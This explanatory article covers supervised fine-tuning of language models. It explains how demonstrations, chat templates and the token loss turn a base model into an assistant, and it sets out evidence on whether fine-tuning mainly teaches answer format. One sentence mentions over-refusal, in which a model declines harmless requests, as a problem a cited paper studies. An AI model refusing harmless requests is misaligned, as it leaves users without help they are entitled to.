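# Supervised fine-tuning as learning the format of helpful answers

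## From predicting text to answering questions

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a stage in training a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and other AI assistants. The model has already learned to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, and SFT trains it further on a much smaller set of examples, each pairing a request with a good response. Before SFT, a model can continue almost any piece of writing but does not reliably answer questions; afterwards it usually does. Because this comparatively small amount of training changes the model's behaviour so much, researchers have asked whether SFT teaches new facts and abilities or mostly the form of a helpful answer.

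### What a base model does with a request

A language model reads and writes text in tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word: common words usually get one each, while a rarer one such as "tiramisu" may take several. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, an estimate of how likely that token is to come next. To write, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the single steps:

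p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it.

Pretraining makes these probabilities accurate. Developers take a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. They adjust the model's weights (the numbers inside it) to make the token that came next more probable. The result is a base model. Any ability it has to write about cooking, French grammar or Python developed because that ability helps predict text.

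This procedure treats a question like any other string of words. A person reads "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" as a request, but a base model predicts how a document containing that line might continue. In a forum post, the next sentence may explain who is coming to dinner. On a page of things to try with a kitchen assistant, the next line is another request. Only some documents continue with a recipe, and the prompt alone gives little indication of which kind of document it belongs to. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses this prompt and gives "Give me a recipe for cake" as an example of an unwanted continuation. That continuation is a quite reasonable prediction, but an answer would begin with something like "Tiramisu is made by".

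*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) lists what usually happens when a base model gets a question. The model may repeat the question, add more questions, supply surrounding context, or give an incoherent or unhelpful answer. Fortune (2022) gave an example of a model adding questions. If told to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, OpenAI's GPT-3 might well start writing similar requests.

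Real continuations from GPT-3 look much like this. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes several. Given a request in French for a short story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more story requests, none of them about a frog. It followed a question about the purpose of a list in a short Python program with four multiple-choice options, lettered A to D, and didn't choose one. When the prompt was "Why is it important to eat socks after meditating?", it added another question about socks, then made up a question-and-answer session on the flavour of the awakened mind.

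The researchers chose those prompts to make a point, but they did not select among the outputs. They also report that GPT-3 answered the Python question about half the time. Context affects how often it succeeds. Two members of the team each spent an hour looking for an introductory text, with a few worked examples, that would get GPT-3 to follow whatever instruction came next, and the best text improved the model's ratings considerably. Steering a model with examples in its prompt, without changing its weights, is called in-context learning.

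### Demonstrations

SFT makes an answer the likely continuation of a prompt without any such preamble. Developers train the base model further on demonstrations, which are prompts each paired with an example of a good response. The model learns to predict the responses token by token, much as it learned to predict web pages before.

InstructGPT set the pattern for today's assistants. OpenAI announced it in January 2022, and Ouyang and colleagues described it in full that March. The SFT set had roughly 13,000 prompts, some from customers and some written by the roughly 40 contractors the team hired. The contractors' prompts came first because few customers sent plain instructions to GPT-3. For each prompt, a contractor worked out what the user probably wanted and wrote a response that provided it. In a related sample of customer prompts, nearly 46 percent asked for a piece of writing of some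 kind, and about 12 percent were open questions.

Before InstructGPT, other projects had fine-tuned models on academic language tasks, such as classification and translation, rewritten as instructions with correct outputs. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two such collections, and the resulting models did slightly worse on customers' prompts than the one trained on 13,000 demonstrations. Their explanation is that classification and question answering, which academics like because a computer can mark them, made up only about 18 percent of what customers wanted. The comparison suggests that the kind of response in the examples can matter more than the number of examples, at least when models are judged by user preference.

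People other than contractors, and models, can also write demonstrations. For *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) took most of their demonstrations from websites where people answer each other's questions, such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and wrote most of the rest themselves. Today models write a large share of demonstrations. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe training a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. They collected prompts from many public sources and had existing models, including QwQ-32B, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4.1, write many of the responses. For some programming prompts, they generated up to 16 responses each and kept those that passed automatic tests. They also removed responses that mentioned other AI developers, which the trained model would otherwise imitate.

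A demonstration must show where the request stops and the response starts. A chat template does this by placing fixed markers around each turn. In the template that Hewitt and colleagues use, one marker comes before the user's prompt and another comes before the assistant's response. The response ends with an end token, a special token that stops the answer when the model predicts it. The wording of the markers seems to matter little. In one experiment, Hewitt and colleagues replaced the names of the two roles with the letters A and B and got nearly the same result.

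When someone uses the fine-tuned model, the software puts their message into the template, adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and lets the model continue from there. The model is still continuing a document, but in every SFT document with this format, the marker was followed by a response and then an end token. Base models usually already have an end token, which separates documents in pretraining. Zhou and colleagues introduced a new one for the end of a turn, in case the old token had acquired another meaning during pretraining.

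### Where fine-tuning sits in the training sequence

SFT comes after pretraining and, in most recipes, before preference training and reinforcement learning (RL). In preference training, the model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better than the other. In RL, it generates its own responses and receives a score for each, for instance from a program that checks the answer to a mathematics problem. InstructGPT combined the two by having contractors rank outputs, training a second model to predict the rankings, and using that model's predictions as the scores for RL.

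Fine-tuning InstructGPT took far less computation than pretraining GPT-3. SFT on the largest version took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a million billion operations per second), just over 0.1 percent of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. RL took 60. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) argues that the procedure had limited room to teach new capabilities because it used less than 2 percent of the computation and data of pretraining, and suggests thinking of it as "unlocking" capabilities that GPT-3 already had.

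Dataset sizes have changed a great deal since then. Olmo 3 is a useful example because the data for every stage was published. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The SFT set for Olmo 3 Instruct, the version that answers directly, has 2,152,112 prompts, more than 150 times as many as InstructGPT's. The set for the 7-billion-parameter version that writes out its reasoning first has about 2.27 million. Preference training for the Instruct version then used about 260,000 prompts, and RL followed. Even so, pretraining and its follow-up stages took about 47 days on the project's cluster, and everything after them took about 9.

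At the largest companies, however, the later stages now use more computation than pretraining. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk at Cornell University, Lambert (2026) showed an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of the combined computation of Anthropic and OpenAI. Between early 2024 and late 2026, pretraining fell from 67 to 7 percent of the total, while RL and the other later stages rose from 5 to 55 percent. OpenAI's argument from small quantities therefore no longer applies to the later stages as a whole. It may still hold for SFT alone, since Lambert describes large-scale RL as the centrepiece of recipes since 2025. SFT is not strictly necessary, as DeepSeek showed in January 2025 by training R1-Zero with RL directly from a base model. But the 2026 recipes that Lambert describes, in which developers train several specialist models and merge them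 into one, still start with a shared round of SFT.

Experiments on base models are harder to interpret when base training included instruction data, so older models often provide cleaner evidence. Ettinger and colleagues put instruction data, which consists of requests followed by responses, into a 100-billion-token stage near the end of base training to prepare their model for later training. Hewitt and colleagues warned in 2024 that this practice was becoming common, so they tested an early Olmo model whose developers had not intentionally included such data, as well as Meta's Llama 2, for which they had no guarantee.

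### Measuring the difference

A request like "plan me a weekend in Lisbon" has no single correct answer, so researchers compare models with each other. A judge sees one response from each model to the same prompt and picks the better one. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins, so 50 percent means the two models are tied. The contractors judged InstructGPT's outputs and preferred them to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3 was given the introductory text with examples. The model trained with SFT alone ranked between the prompted GPT-3 and the final InstructGPT model.

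Human judges are slow and cost money, so a language model often judges the responses instead. In the widely used benchmark AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's response to each of 805 instructions with a fixed baseline response. It gives a probability that the model's response is better, and the average of these probabilities is the model's win rate.

Judges of this sort strongly favor longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) compared a model's ordinary responses with those it gave when told either to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. The concise responses won 22.9 percent of comparisons and the detailed ones won 64.3 percent, against a baseline of 50 percent.

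Their remedy is a statistical correction. They fit a formula that predicts the judge's verdicts from three quantities:

p(win) = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

The model term represents the general quality of the model's responses. The length term depends on how much longer the model's response is than the baseline's, with a diminishing effect as the gap grows, and the instruction term accounts for some prompts being harder than others. The logistic function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. After fitting the formula, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recompute the win rate, which estimates what it would have been if both responses were equally long. The same model's win rate now varies only between 41.9 and 51.6 percent. The corrected ranking of models also agrees better with a large public vote by human users, with the correlation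 rising from 0.94 to 0.98.

Hewitt and colleagues compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with the same model after SFT, and the base model had a length-corrected win rate of 2.4 percent. The rate for the early Olmo model was 4.7 percent. The correction removes only the effect of length. If a judge also favours bulleted lists, which Dubois and colleagues name among the known distortions, that preference still affects the score.

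### Format and content

Length and lists are both part of an answer's format, which is whatever stays the same when every fact in the answer is replaced. An answer to the tiramisu request might open with a sentence about the dish, list the ingredients, number the steps and end with a friendly tip about leaving it in the fridge overnight. If the facts were replaced with those for a lemon tart, in reply to a request for lemon tart, the ingredients, quantities and oven temperature would change. The order of the parts, the approximate length and the friendly tone would stay the same, and the answer would still give the recipe that was requested. Format therefore covers structure, length, tone and the practice of answering what was asked.

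InstructGPT's answer to the question about eating socks had the format of a careful, well-informed reply, but its content was nonsense. After its full training, including RL, the model replied that there was no clear answer but many theories, and that some experts believe eating a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. Format and content are harder to separate when the layout of an answer helps produce the content, as in a mathematical solution whose written steps lead to the result.

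Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a model on only 1,000 demonstrations and turned the distinction into a general claim about alignment, their word for the training that follows pretraining. Their superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which format to use with people.

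## How the training step picks up what demonstrations share

The training procedure gives some support to this hypothesis. SFT changes a model's weights in many small steps, each of which corrects the errors the model makes in predicting a few demonstrations. Corrections for a pattern that recurs across demonstrations, such as a way of opening an answer, add up, while a fact that appears in only one demonstration produces a correction only when the model trains on that demonstration.

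### The loss

To train on a demonstration, the software runs the model over the prompt and response together and records the probability that the model gives to each token of the response. Each prediction starts from the demonstration's own earlier tokens, even where the model would have written something else. The loss is a single number for how poorly the model predicted the response:

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

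Here x is the prompt, and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the response, including the end token. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. A token the model gave a probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 nats.

Developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum. Every probability in the formula still depends on the prompt x, but training does not correct the model's predictions of the user's text. Users supply their own prompts, so there seems little point in teaching a model to produce them.

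That reasoning is plausible, but the results are mixed. In *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) included the prompt in the loss and left out only the template's markers. On a set of 13,533 demonstrations with long prompts and brief responses, this raised the win rate of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 4.4 to 9.8 percent on an older version of AlpacaEval. On LIMA's demonstrations, which have short prompts and long responses, the win rate stayed at about 33 percent. The benefit was also larger with fewer demonstrations. They argue that a model soon overfits when the responses are few or brief, and that training it to predict the prompts as well reduces this.

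They also tried a more direct restraint, a penalty for moving the model's predictions away from the base model's. When they trained on LIMA's demonstrations, the penalty brought scores on academic tests almost back to the base model's level. But it also cut the win rate on the current AlpacaEval from 2.58 to 0.06 percent, so the model had more or less stopped answering. SFT has to change some predictions a lot to work at all.

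In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) gave prompt and response tokens separate weights between 0 and 1. They trained 525 models, covering 15 pairings of a base model with a dataset. The standard loss never produced the best average score, and full weight on both prompt and response produced it in one pairing. The best weights beat the standard loss by 6.55 percent on average. Some of that gain probably comes from picking the best of 35 settings on the same benchmarks used to report it. Still, a small weight on the prompt seems harmless and often helps.

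### The correction at each token

The loss measures the error, and its gradient determines the correction. At each position, the last layer of the model produces a score z for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵥ = exp(zᵥ) / Σᵤ exp(zᵤ)

If the demonstration's next token is y, the loss at this position is

−log p_y = −z_y + log Σᵤ exp(zᵤ)

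The gradient says how much this loss would change with a small change in each score. The derivative of the second term with respect to zᵥ is pᵥ. The first term contributes −1 for the target token and 0 for every other token. The gradient is therefore

- pᵥ − 1 for the target token,
- pᵥ for every other token.

Training moves each score against its gradient. The target token's score rises in proportion to how far its probability was below 1, and every other token's score falls in proportion to that token's own probability. If the model already gives the target nearly all the probability, the scores barely change.

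Suppose a demonstration answers a question about a small museum. It opens with "Certainly", says the museum is in Paris, and names its founder. The base model can guess the city but not the founder. The probabilities below are invented for illustration, and each item is treated as one token.

| Token in the response | Probability before training | Loss in nats | Upward push on its score |
|---|---|---|---|
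| Opening word | 0.02 | 3.9 | 0.98 |
| City, a fact the model predicts | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Founder, a fact it lacks | 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.999 |

The model already predicts the city well, so that token needs little correction, and a demonstration full of familiar facts teaches mostly its format. The founder's name, which the model doesn't know, has the largest loss of the three and produces a slightly larger update than the opening word, so a single training step doesn't inherently favour format over an unknown fact.

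### Why repetition favours format

The difference appears over many steps. Suppose 300 of 1,000 demonstrations open with "Certainly". At the starting probability of 0.02, those 300 push the word's score up by a total of 300 × 0.98 = 294, and the other 700 push it down by 700 × 0.02 = 14. The founder's name, which appears in only one demonstration, gets a single upward push of 0.999. As "Certainly" becomes more likely, the upward pushes shrink and the downward pushes grow, until they balance at a probability of 0.3, where 300 × 0.7 equals 700 × 0.3. If the opening can't be predicted from the prompt, the model ends up using "Certainly" about as often as the demonstrations do.

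The sum assumes that a correction made after one prompt carries over to others. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, worked out when it does. For a small step, the change in the model's log-probabilities in some other context is approximately

Δ log p ≈ −η · A · K · G

G is the gradient from the last section, the predicted probabilities minus the target, and η is the step size. K measures how similarly the scores in the two contexts depend on the weights, and A converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities. When K is close to zero, training in one context has almost no effect in the other. Ren and Sutherland illustrate how training can carry over with a network that recognises handwritten digits. Training it on a 4 also makes it more likely to label a 9 as a 4, because the two look alike.

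In SFT, the position just after the assistant's marker should be similar across demonstrations, whatever the question was, so a correction to the opening word carries over well from one demonstration to others. A correction to the name of a museum's founder should carry over less, because the name follows a passage about that museum and few other demonstrations contain anything like it.

Ren and Sutherland tested their account by fine-tuning models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 demonstrations. For 500 of the prompts, they measured, at regular intervals, the probability of the training response and of several alternatives. The training response became steadily more likely. Paraphrases of it and a good answer to a different question from outside the training set became more likely at first, then less likely. Random strings of words became less likely from the start. Since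 probabilities sum to one, raising the probability of the training response pushes down the probability of everything else. This effect outweighs the indirect increase for other responses once the model predicts the training response well and the corrections from training become small.

Two equally wrong answers to a question changed differently during training. A response that belonged to another question in the training set kept gaining probability throughout, while an answer from outside the training set gained only early on, though it probably had much the same form. The model seems to have first learned what good responses have in common and later learned particular responses. Ren and Sutherland suggest that learning particular responses could produce hallucinations, fluent statements with no basis, when a model answers one question with material from its training answer to another.

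*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the formula to over-refusal, in which a model declines harmless requests, and considers only the first token of the response to keep the calculation manageable. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) develops a score for each token's influence that can identify harmful tokens before the weights change.

In *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, Zhang and Wu (2024) compared the learning of style and facts more directly. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL and two sizes of Llama 2 on up to a million biomedical abstracts. To measure style, they had ChatGPT rewrite abstracts in a casual voice without changing the content, then tracked how much more probability the model assigned to the original than to the rewrite. They measured topic and facts the same way, using rewrites that changed only the topic or only the facts.

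The preference for academic style and biomedical topics grew quickly, within 1,000 to 10,000 abstracts, and was strongest in the first ten tokens. Training a few hundredths of a percent of the model's parameters was enough to produce it. Factual learning was slower, was spread evenly through the text, and was weaker when few parameters could change. The training texts were plain documents with no prompts, so the experiment didn't test question answering. But it does show that the model's early tokens come to reflect what the training texts share.

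The forgetting caused by fine-tuning may follow a similarly simple pattern. In *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, Jin and Ren tabulated how much each new training task made a model forget each of many earlier examples. A low-rank approximation often fitted well, meaning that a few numbers for each task and each example could reproduce most of the table. If every new demonstration disturbed the model in its own way, the approximation would fit badly.

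### Shared facts and memorised ones

The argument so far applies to anything that demonstrations repeat, including format. Zhang and Wu's models learned the topic of their training texts as readily as the style. If hundreds of responses name the company that made the assistant, the model will learn the name. A shared shortcut can even make answers less accurate. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan show in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* that training on little-known facts can teach a model to give a generic, plausible answer whoever the question is about.

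Some habits are hard to classify as either format or substance. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes Qwen models that stopped laying out their mathematical reasoning in their usual way after training on another model's outputs. One hypothesis in the post is that a model reasons poorly in an unfamiliar style. If so, a habit of layout can affect whether the answer is right.

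Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, tested the usual contrast between learning style and learning facts on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. To test style, they rewrote chatbot conversations in ten tones, from formal to sycophantic, and trained a separate model on 500 to 700 conversations for each tone. Another model then matched the trained models' responses to the correct tone 96.3 percent of the time. To test facts, they trained on 259 Wikipedia articles about events after the model's training data ended, then asked questions such as what heat index a Philippine town had recorded on a given day. The model answered 11 percent of the questions correctly.

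The two tests differ in several ways, so they don't by themselves show that style is easier to teach than facts. Zhao and colleagues estimate that a tone amounts to about five bits of information, while the articles contained hundreds of separate facts. The tone models were trained and tested on conversations, whereas the other model was trained on articles and tested with questions. The researchers varied these conditions separately in some 4,000 further experiments. Question-and-answer pairs taught facts much better than articles did, and numbers were harder to learn than categories. It made little difference whether a fact concerned the real world or a persona for the model to adopt. They conclude that there is no basic divide between teaching style and teaching facts. That fits the repetition argument quite well, since a tone is a small amount of information that every training example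 repeats.

A model can memorise a fact that appears in only one demonstration if training repeats that demonstration. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on LIMA's 1,000 demonstrations up to 15 times, so a fact that occurred once in the data could produce 15 corrections. How much a model memorises this way varies. Shi and colleagues gave fine-tuned models their own training prompts and measured the overlap between the outputs and the training responses with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on shared runs of words. The model trained on LIMA scored 18, while models trained on six other datasets scored between 61 and 72. The LIMA model had learned to answer in the required manner but could not recite most of its training answers. The higher scores may not all reflect memorisation, because a short answer to an easy question leaves little room for variation.

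Even after repeated passes, a model may not learn everything. In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned training examples into multiple-choice questions and tested models on them once the loss had stopped falling. Across ten datasets, an average of 15.3 percent of examples remained unlearned, meaning that the model chose the right option in less than a fifth of repeated attempts. They trace some of these failures to missing background knowledge and others to rare patterns that received too little training. In the Wikipedia experiment, Zhao and colleagues also trained until the loss stopped falling. Their model had presumably become good at predicting the articles, but it could rarely use them to answer a question.

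### Fine-tuning as a choice among kinds of text

There is a second way to explain why a little training goes so far. Pretraining data contains many kinds of text, including forum arguments, exam papers, lists of prompts and helpful answers. If k stands for a kind of text, a base model's predictions resemble a weighted average:

p(response | prompt) = Σₖ p(k | prompt) · p(response | prompt, k)

*PICLe* (2024) uses a formula of this form, with personas as the kinds, and *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) describes a base model as a mixture of implicit authors. On this account, the base model can already produce helpful answers but gives them too little weight, and SFT raises that weight. Zhou and colleagues' description of alignment as selecting a "subdistribution of formats" suggests the same account.

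Bayes' rule shows how fast such a weight could change. Suppose helpful answers start with a weight of 0.01, and one demonstration's response is 100 times as probable if the text is a helpful answer as it is otherwise. The new weight is

(0.01 × 100) / (0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 0.50

A second demonstration of the same strength would bring it to 0.99. A response of several hundred tokens can easily reach a ratio of 100, since this takes only two tokens that are each ten times as probable.

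Gradient descent would move the weights in the same direction as Bayes' rule. If a model had an explicit softmax score for each kind of text, the gradient of the loss with respect to that score would be the current weight minus the weight given by Bayes' rule. For helpful answers in the example, this is 0.01 − 0.50 = −0.49, so a training step would raise their weight. This is the same prediction-minus-target rule as before, applied to kinds of text instead of tokens.

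Some experiments support this account. Hewitt and colleagues tested whether a model gives the right response to an instruction a higher probability than a response to some other instruction. The Llama 2 base model did so in 80.4 percent of cases, and the same model after SFT did so in 77.4 percent. Evidently the base model could already match answers to questions but lacked a preference for answers over other continuations. Chatterjee and colleagues found that training on the prompts alone, with no weight on the responses, often improved instruction following too. This makes some sense if the prompts are evidence about the kind of document.

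But the analogy is limited. Zhou and colleagues gave LIMA a new end-of-turn token, which the model could not have learned to use by choosing among existing kinds of text. A single overall weight for each kind cannot be right either, because a model that Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned only on poems still gave ordinary answers to requests unrelated to poetry. The weights would have to depend on the prompt, and the mixture formula does not specify how training on one prompt should change the weights for another. Ren and Sutherland's K is meant to measure this effect.

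Their experiment is also evidence that SFT does more than change the mixture weights. If SFT only favoured good answers as a kind, paraphrases of the training responses should have kept gaining probability, but they gained at first and then lost it. The mixture account seems a reasonable description of early training, before the model starts to fit particular responses. Real models don't store the weights for kinds of text separately, so the changes that favour helpful answers can also alter the facts in those answers.

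### When the loss and the quality of answers disagree

LIMA's loss on new demonstrations was a poor guide to how well training was going. Zhou and colleagues tracked the model's perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token, on 2,000 Stack Exchange examples kept out of training. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Perplexity rose during training, which usually means overfitting, but ChatGPT's grades for the model's answers rose too. They saw similar trends in smaller models and with other mixtures of training data. They chose by hand which version of the model to keep, from between the 5th and 10th passes through the data, using 50 prompts reserved for that choice.

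The two measures can diverge because they depend on different tokens. Perplexity covers every token of one particular human answer, including names, examples and turns of phrase that another good answer would not contain. Suppose further training lowers the probability of one such word from 0.001 to 0.0001. The loss on that word rises by 2.3 nats, even though the model was already unlikely to write it. If the probability of a suitable opening rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the loss falls by only 0.4 nats, but many more answers start well. Consistent with this, Ren and Sutherland found that good responses from outside the training set became less likely as training continued.

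Loss can also fall without the model's responses getting better. When Shi and colleagues included LIMA's prompts in the training loss, the average loss on responses from another dataset fell from 1.32 to 1.17 nats per token, but the win rate did not improve.

ChatGPT's grades are also biased toward formatted answers. Zhou and colleagues asked it to rate helpfulness from 1 to 6, and their description of the top grade calls for headings, bullet points or numbered lists. Some of the rise in measured quality may therefore have come from the formatting that the demonstrations taught.

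## Which word predictions change

If training favours whatever demonstrations have in common, SFT should mainly change how a model predicts openings, connectives and list markers, and have less effect on how it predicts facts. Lin and colleagues looked for this pattern by running base models over answers from their tuned versions, which had been through SFT and in some cases RL.

### Replaying an answer through the base model

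The tuned model first answers a prompt, picking its most probable token at every step. The base model then reads the prompt and predicts the next token at each point in the answer, always continuing from the tuned model's earlier tokens rather than its own. This gives every token of the answer a rank among the base model's predictions. Lin and colleagues call a token unshifted if the base model ranked it first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

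One example compares Llama-2-7b with its chat version on the question "What breed dog is the smallest?" "Thank", a common opening for the chat model, is among the tokens that shift most often. But the base model can continue fluently to the right answer once it is given "Thank you for asking! The". "Chihuahua" is the base model's first choice at that point in the chat model's reply, and most of the words about the dog's weight and length are also unshifted.

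Over 1,000 prompts, 77.7 percent of the chat model's tokens were the base model's first choice, and 92.2 percent were in its top three. Lin and colleagues repeated the measurement on two more pairs of models:

| Base model and tuned model | Later training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b and Llama-2-7b-chat | SFT and RL | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| Llama-2-7b and Vicuna-7b | SFT | 82.4% | 12.8% | 4.8% |
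| Mistral-7b and Mistral-7b-instruct | SFT | 82.2% | 12.5% | 5.2% |

The paper's text rounds the shares of shifted tokens to between 5 and 7 percent. For SFT alone, 5 percent is the better figure, because the tuned model in the pair with the most shifted tokens was also trained with RL. Vicuna and Llama-2-7b-chat start from the same base model, so the gap of three percentage points between them must come from their later training. RL may be responsible, but the two models also learned from different demonstrations.

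A marginal token often makes little difference to the answer. In a reply about who created Superman, for example, either "artists" or "writers" would have fit after the words "two American comic book". The chat model gave "artists" a probability of 48 percent and "writers" 45 percent, while the base model gave "writers" 58 percent and ranked "artists" third.

### Which words shift, and where

Most of the frequently shifted tokens could appear in an answer on any subject. They include openers such as "Thank", "Hello" and "Sure", connectives such as "However" and "Additionally", and tokens such as "Here" and "1" that lead into a list. Others appear in refusals and warnings, such as "cannot", "sorry", and the first piece of "Remember", which introduces a closing reminder. Refusals may be especially prominent because a fifth of the test prompts were harmful requests. The end token comes first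 in the lists for all three pairs.

These lists of frequently shifted tokens are limited evidence about facts, because a word has to shift in many answers to be listed, and a particular name or date will seldom appear in more than a few of 1,000 answers. Factual words could make up a fair share of the shifted tokens and still be missing from the lists. Lin and colleagues show examples that suggest otherwise, but they don't report what fraction of factual words shifted.

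Shifts also become less common as an answer goes on. After about the fifth token, the tuned model's choice ranks better than fifth, on average, in the base model's list. The base model's probability for that choice keeps rising and can approach 1 near the end. The KL divergence, which measures how far apart the two models' full sets of probabilities are, also falls.

### How much the agreement proves

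Some of this agreement is built into the method, which counts matching predictions even when the preceding text leaves almost no alternative. For example, the Llama tokenizer splits "Siegel", the name of one of Superman's creators, into "Sie" and "gel", and almost nothing but "gel" can follow "Jerry Sie". The later words in a stock phrase are similarly predictable, as is the 3 that follows items 1 and 2 in a list. Agreement in these cases reveals little about what the two models have in common.

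A more serious problem is that the base model reads an answer whose style the tuned model has already set, and after each disagreement the software continues with the tuned model's token. At a rate of 7.8 percent, a 200-token answer contains about 16 shifted tokens. A base model writing alone would probably diverge at one of the first, and might never reach the sentence about the Chihuahua. The high percentages describe its predictions within a helpful answer, which are much easier to make than predictions from a question alone. This also helps explain why shifts become less frequent, since later tokens follow more of the tuned model's text.

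The method may also overstate the effect of fine-tuning, because the two models read the same question in different templates. In the Superman example, the chat model's template contained a long instruction to be helpful, respectful and safe, which the base model's did not. Some of the shift toward careful wording may therefore come from that instruction rather than from changes in the weights.

Even if the percentages were exact, a small share of tokens could include the hardest decisions. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of a weak chess engine that may choose the same move as a strong one 95 percent of the time. Working out which 5 percent of its moves to change, and how, could still be very complicated. One word can also determine whether an answer is right. When Lin and colleagues asked whether Facebook had changed its name, Mistral-7b-instruct began with "No". Its base model, steered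 only by their prompting method URIAL, began with "Yes" and correctly named Meta.

Hewitt and colleagues then tested how complicated the necessary changes are by writing some of them by hand. They multiplied the base model's probability for each token w, given the text x so far, by a second probability that came from three simple rules:

p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) · p_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

Z(x) rescales the results so that they sum to 1. The first rule makes the end token steadily more likely as the response gets longer. The second raises or lowers the scores of 15 particular tokens by fixed amounts at every position. The third penalises any token already in the response. None of the rules depends on what the user asked.

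With the rules, the Llama 2 base model won 24.4 percent of comparisons against the same model after SFT, up from 2.4 percent without them. Removing any one rule lowered the win rate, to 10.4 percent without the end-token rule, 14.3 percent without the repetition penalty and 16.3 percent without the 15 fixed changes. A good part of what makes a base model answer at all is evidently simple. But 24.4 percent is far below the 50 percent of a tie, so SFT adds a lot that the rules leave out.

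### Newer models

Most recent measurements of this kind concern models that reason at length. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) found, like Lin and colleagues, that base models and ordinary instruction-tuned ones disagree less as the answer proceeds, and that disagreement then stays low. In *The Imitation Game* (2026), Zhang, Liao and colleagues applied the same ranking method to models they had trained on step-by-step solutions derived from computer programs. In one comparison, 78.9 percent of tokens were unshifted and 5.5 percent were shifted, and RL shifted fewer tokens than SFT did.

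Those figures are close to the ones from 2023, but they measure the effect of additional training on a model that could already respond to questions. The starting models were from the Qwen3 family and a distilled version of DeepSeek R1, and at least the second had already learned from another model's answers. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) starts from a base model, Qwen2.5-32B, replays answers from versions trained with RL, and compares the full sets of probabilities instead of ranks. As its title suggests, changes at a small number of positions can matter a lot, and the chess comparison raises the same possibility for SFT.

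### Adding a few tuned words to a base model's answer

The replay method's weakness is that the tuned model writes all the text. Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) ran the reverse test in *Nudging*, in which a large base model wrote most of the answer and a small tuned model supplied occasional words.

The base model's uncertainty is a good guide to where it and its tuned version disagree, and so to where the small model should step in. When Llama-2-70b gave its first choice a probability below 0.1 on grade-school mathematics problems, it disagreed with its chat version more than 90 percent of the time. Its top probability was below 0.5 at 11 percent of all positions, yet these included over 80 percent of the shifted positions, where the two models disagreed. Small and large tuned models also tended to predict similar words at shifted positions. On open-ended prompts, the large Llama 2 chat model's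 first choice at these positions was among the small one's top three about 70 percent of the time, though for Olmo the figure was only 47 percent.

Based on these findings, the procedure has the base model write until the probability of its most likely next word drops below a threshold, 0.4 for Llama 2 and 0.3 for the other two families. The small tuned model then adds one word, and the base model continues. The small model also determines when the answer ends. It supplies about a tenth of the tokens.

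In one problem from the paper, 39 girls and 4 boys try out for a basketball team, 26 of them get called back, and the task is to find how many didn't make the cut. The base model Llama-2-70b immediately gave the wrong answer, 21. When a small chat model added words such as "Sure, I'd" and "So, let's", Llama-2-70b worked through the steps and got the correct answer, 17.

Fei and colleagues compared average scores on 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge:

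| Large base model | Base model alone | Small tuned model alone | The two together | Large tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70b | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-2-27b | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo-7b | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

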